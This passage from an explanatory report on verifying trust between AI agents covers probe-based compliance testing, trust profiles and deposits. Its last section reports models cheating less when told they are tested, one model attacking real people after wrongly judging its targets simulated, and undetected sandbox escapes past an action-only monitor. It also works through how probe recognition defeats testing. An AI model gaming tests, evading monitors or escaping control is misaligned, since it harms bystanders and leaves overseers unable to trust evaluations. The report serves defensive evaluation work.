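A buyer can also test a peer directly. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the skills listed on its agent card. It reads the card and generates three types of probe. For an agent that looks up current weather, an in-scope probe asks about the weather in Paris. An out-of-scope probe asks it to schedule a meeting, which it should refuse. A near-miss probe asks how much snow Boston got last winter, which is about weather but not current conditions.

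A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1. AgentTrust then compares the answer with the execution trace, a record of the tools the agent actually used:

- If the trace shows no violation, the rating stands.
- If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves the rating.
- If the agent answered from memory when it should have looked something up, the rating for that probe becomes zero.
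- If the agent used a tool outside its declared skills, even once, its score for the entire test becomes zero.

The last rule is meant to catch an agent that calls a tool it never declared, then politely says it can only help with the weather. The reply alone would earn a high rating. The rule sets the score to zero, so dozens of good answers can't offset one such call.

The rule also means that one mistake by AgentTrust can give an honest agent a score of zero. AgentTrust learns which tools an agent normally uses by watching the in-scope probes, and another language model judges whether those tools match the agent's declared skills. Red Hat concedes that an agent with dozens of tools may have legitimate ones that the probes never trigger. If AgentTrust wrongly reports an undeclared tool in 1% of probes, an honest agent has an 18% chance of a zero in a test of 20 probes and a 39% chance in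 a test of 50. Lengthening the test therefore mostly gives honest agents more chances to fail, when it should make the score more reliable. A better response to a single violation would be to suspend the score until a person has looked at the trace.

Red Hat reports no error rates. It notes that AgentTrust tests only single exchanges and that the model judging the answers may have the same blind spots as the agent it judges. The manufacturer can send probes to the supplier's agent, but the traces are on the supplier's systems. Without them, the manufacturer sees only the polite refusal. If the supplier provides the traces, the manufacturer faces the lying endpoint problem again unless something outside the supplier's control verifies them.

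### A profile in place of one score

AgentTrust tests whether a peer keeps to its declared skills, and Wang's system whether an action has proper authority and a usable record. A single trust score would blur that difference. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey of work on open agent networks, divide trust into five dimensions, which can serve as headings for a profile:

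| Dimension | Question about the supplier's agent |
|---|---|
| Entity and capability | Is it the supplier's agent, and can it do what its card lists? |
| Authorisation and delegation | May it announce a new account, and may its helpers? |
| Information and provenance | Where did the account number come from? |
| Coordination and group robustness | Could one bad agent in the chain corrupt the result? |
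| Accountability and settlement | Who answers for a wrong payment, and on what record? |

In the case of the misread bank letter, the supplier's agent would do well on the first two questions and badly on the third and fourth. Its average score might still be high enough for payment, but the profile would show the manufacturer what to check. AgentTrust's tests cover part of the first row, and the tests of Wang's system cover parts of the second and fifth. Neither checks whether an account number is correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain can preserve a record of where information came from but can't determine whether the information is correct.

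An agent can also have a separate score for each task. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* argues that a single overall score is unsuitable for assigning work, because an agent may be excellent at one skill and useless at another. For example, one agent might be right about 99% of deliveries and 60% of invoices, while a rival is right about 85% of both. If the two tasks are equally common, the rival has the higher average, so a buyer with one score per agent would give it all the work and get 85% right. With separate scores, the buyer would give deliveries to the first agent and invoices to the rival, and get 92% right.

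Scoring each skill separately leaves less evidence for each score. Under the beta formula, an agent with twenty successes and no failures scores 0.95. If those successes are spread evenly over five skills, the agent scores only 0.83 on each.

### Comparing designs on paper

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares whole designs by which of six trust mechanisms they rely on. It examines A2A, ERC-8004 and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard from Google, PayPal and others for purchases that agents make on a user's behalf.

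| Mechanism | What it rests on | A main weakness | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials | Credentials can outlast good behaviour | Login and connection only | Yes | Optional |
| Claim | The agent's own description | Nobody has verified it | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Proof | Signatures, attestation or mathematical proofs | A harmful policy can run exactly as proved | No | Signed authorisations | Optional |
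| Stake | A deposit the agent can lose | Fraud may pay more than the deposit | No | No | Optional |
| Reputation | Ratings and past results | Fake reviews, and slow reactions | No | No | Yes |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Limits can fail or block useful work | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They would rely on proof and stake for high-impact actions and use credentials to establish identity. Reputation could influence which peers an agent considers, but it would never exempt a peer from a safety check.

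Stake is the one mechanism in the table that has played little part in the proposals so far. For a deposit to deter a fraudster who cares only about money and keeps the proceeds even when caught, the expected loss has to exceed the gain:

deposit × chance of being caught > gain from fraud

If a cheat stood to gain €40,000 and had an even chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be more than €80,000 to deter them. Few suppliers would lock up that much to send one invoice, and Hu and Rong warn that large deposits favour rich participants. A deposit also wouldn't deter an attacker who has hijacked a supplier's agent, because the supplier would lose the money.

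Their recommendations form four tiers. The lowest covers read-only requests, and the next covers small, reversible payments. The third requires strong proof, a deposit matched to the worst possible loss, and human review only in exceptional cases. The highest adds human control for critical or life-critical decisions. The €40,000 payment would probably fall in the third tier, where the agent could pass attestation even if a hidden instruction had hijacked it. The manufacturer should therefore define every new bank account as an exceptional case.

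The comparison relies on reasoning without measurements, so it can show that a design lacks a mechanism but not how well a mechanism works in use. ERC-8004 has something in every row, but optional protections don't help a buyer if nobody uses them. Xiong and colleagues found that its open ratings were cheap to manipulate and almost never linked to a real task. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports that a second field study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, also found many registrations and little real activity.

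### Peers that behave differently when tested

All direct testing assumes that a peer treats a probe like any other request, which is becoming less safe to assume. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. The figure comes from one model in one test, and it doesn't measure how often the model acted on that possibility.

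Some models may behave differently when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that placed models in a test that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the test measured agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

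Awareness of being tested also shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues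 recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a test.

A test can be much less reliable if the agent being tested recognises probes. Suppose a compromised agent misbehaves on 10% of ordinary requests, but recognises 90% of probes and behaves perfectly on those. It will misbehave on only 1% of probes overall, so a test of 100 probes has a 37% chance of finding nothing. If the agent recognised no probes, that chance would be about 0.003%.

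Execution traces help because they show actions as well as words, but agents can sometimes hide their actions too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, describes a test in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

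The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which companies use agents. A buyer can also hide probes in its normal business. For example, its purchasing agent could ask about a delivery whose date it already knows, in the same words and at the same hours as its other questions. Rechecking a random sample of real work is better still, because it gives the peer nothing artificial to recognise. Neither method works well against an attacker who waits for a rare, expensive request.

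Passing a probe should count for much less than failing one. If 1% of peers are compromised and fail a given probe 10% of the time because they recognise most probes, while sound peers fail it 1% of the time, a failure raises the chance that a peer is compromised from 1% to about 9%. A pass lowers it only to 0.9%. Even after a failure, the peer is probably sound, so the purchasing agent should hold its risky requests and have a person investigate before anyone cuts the peer off.
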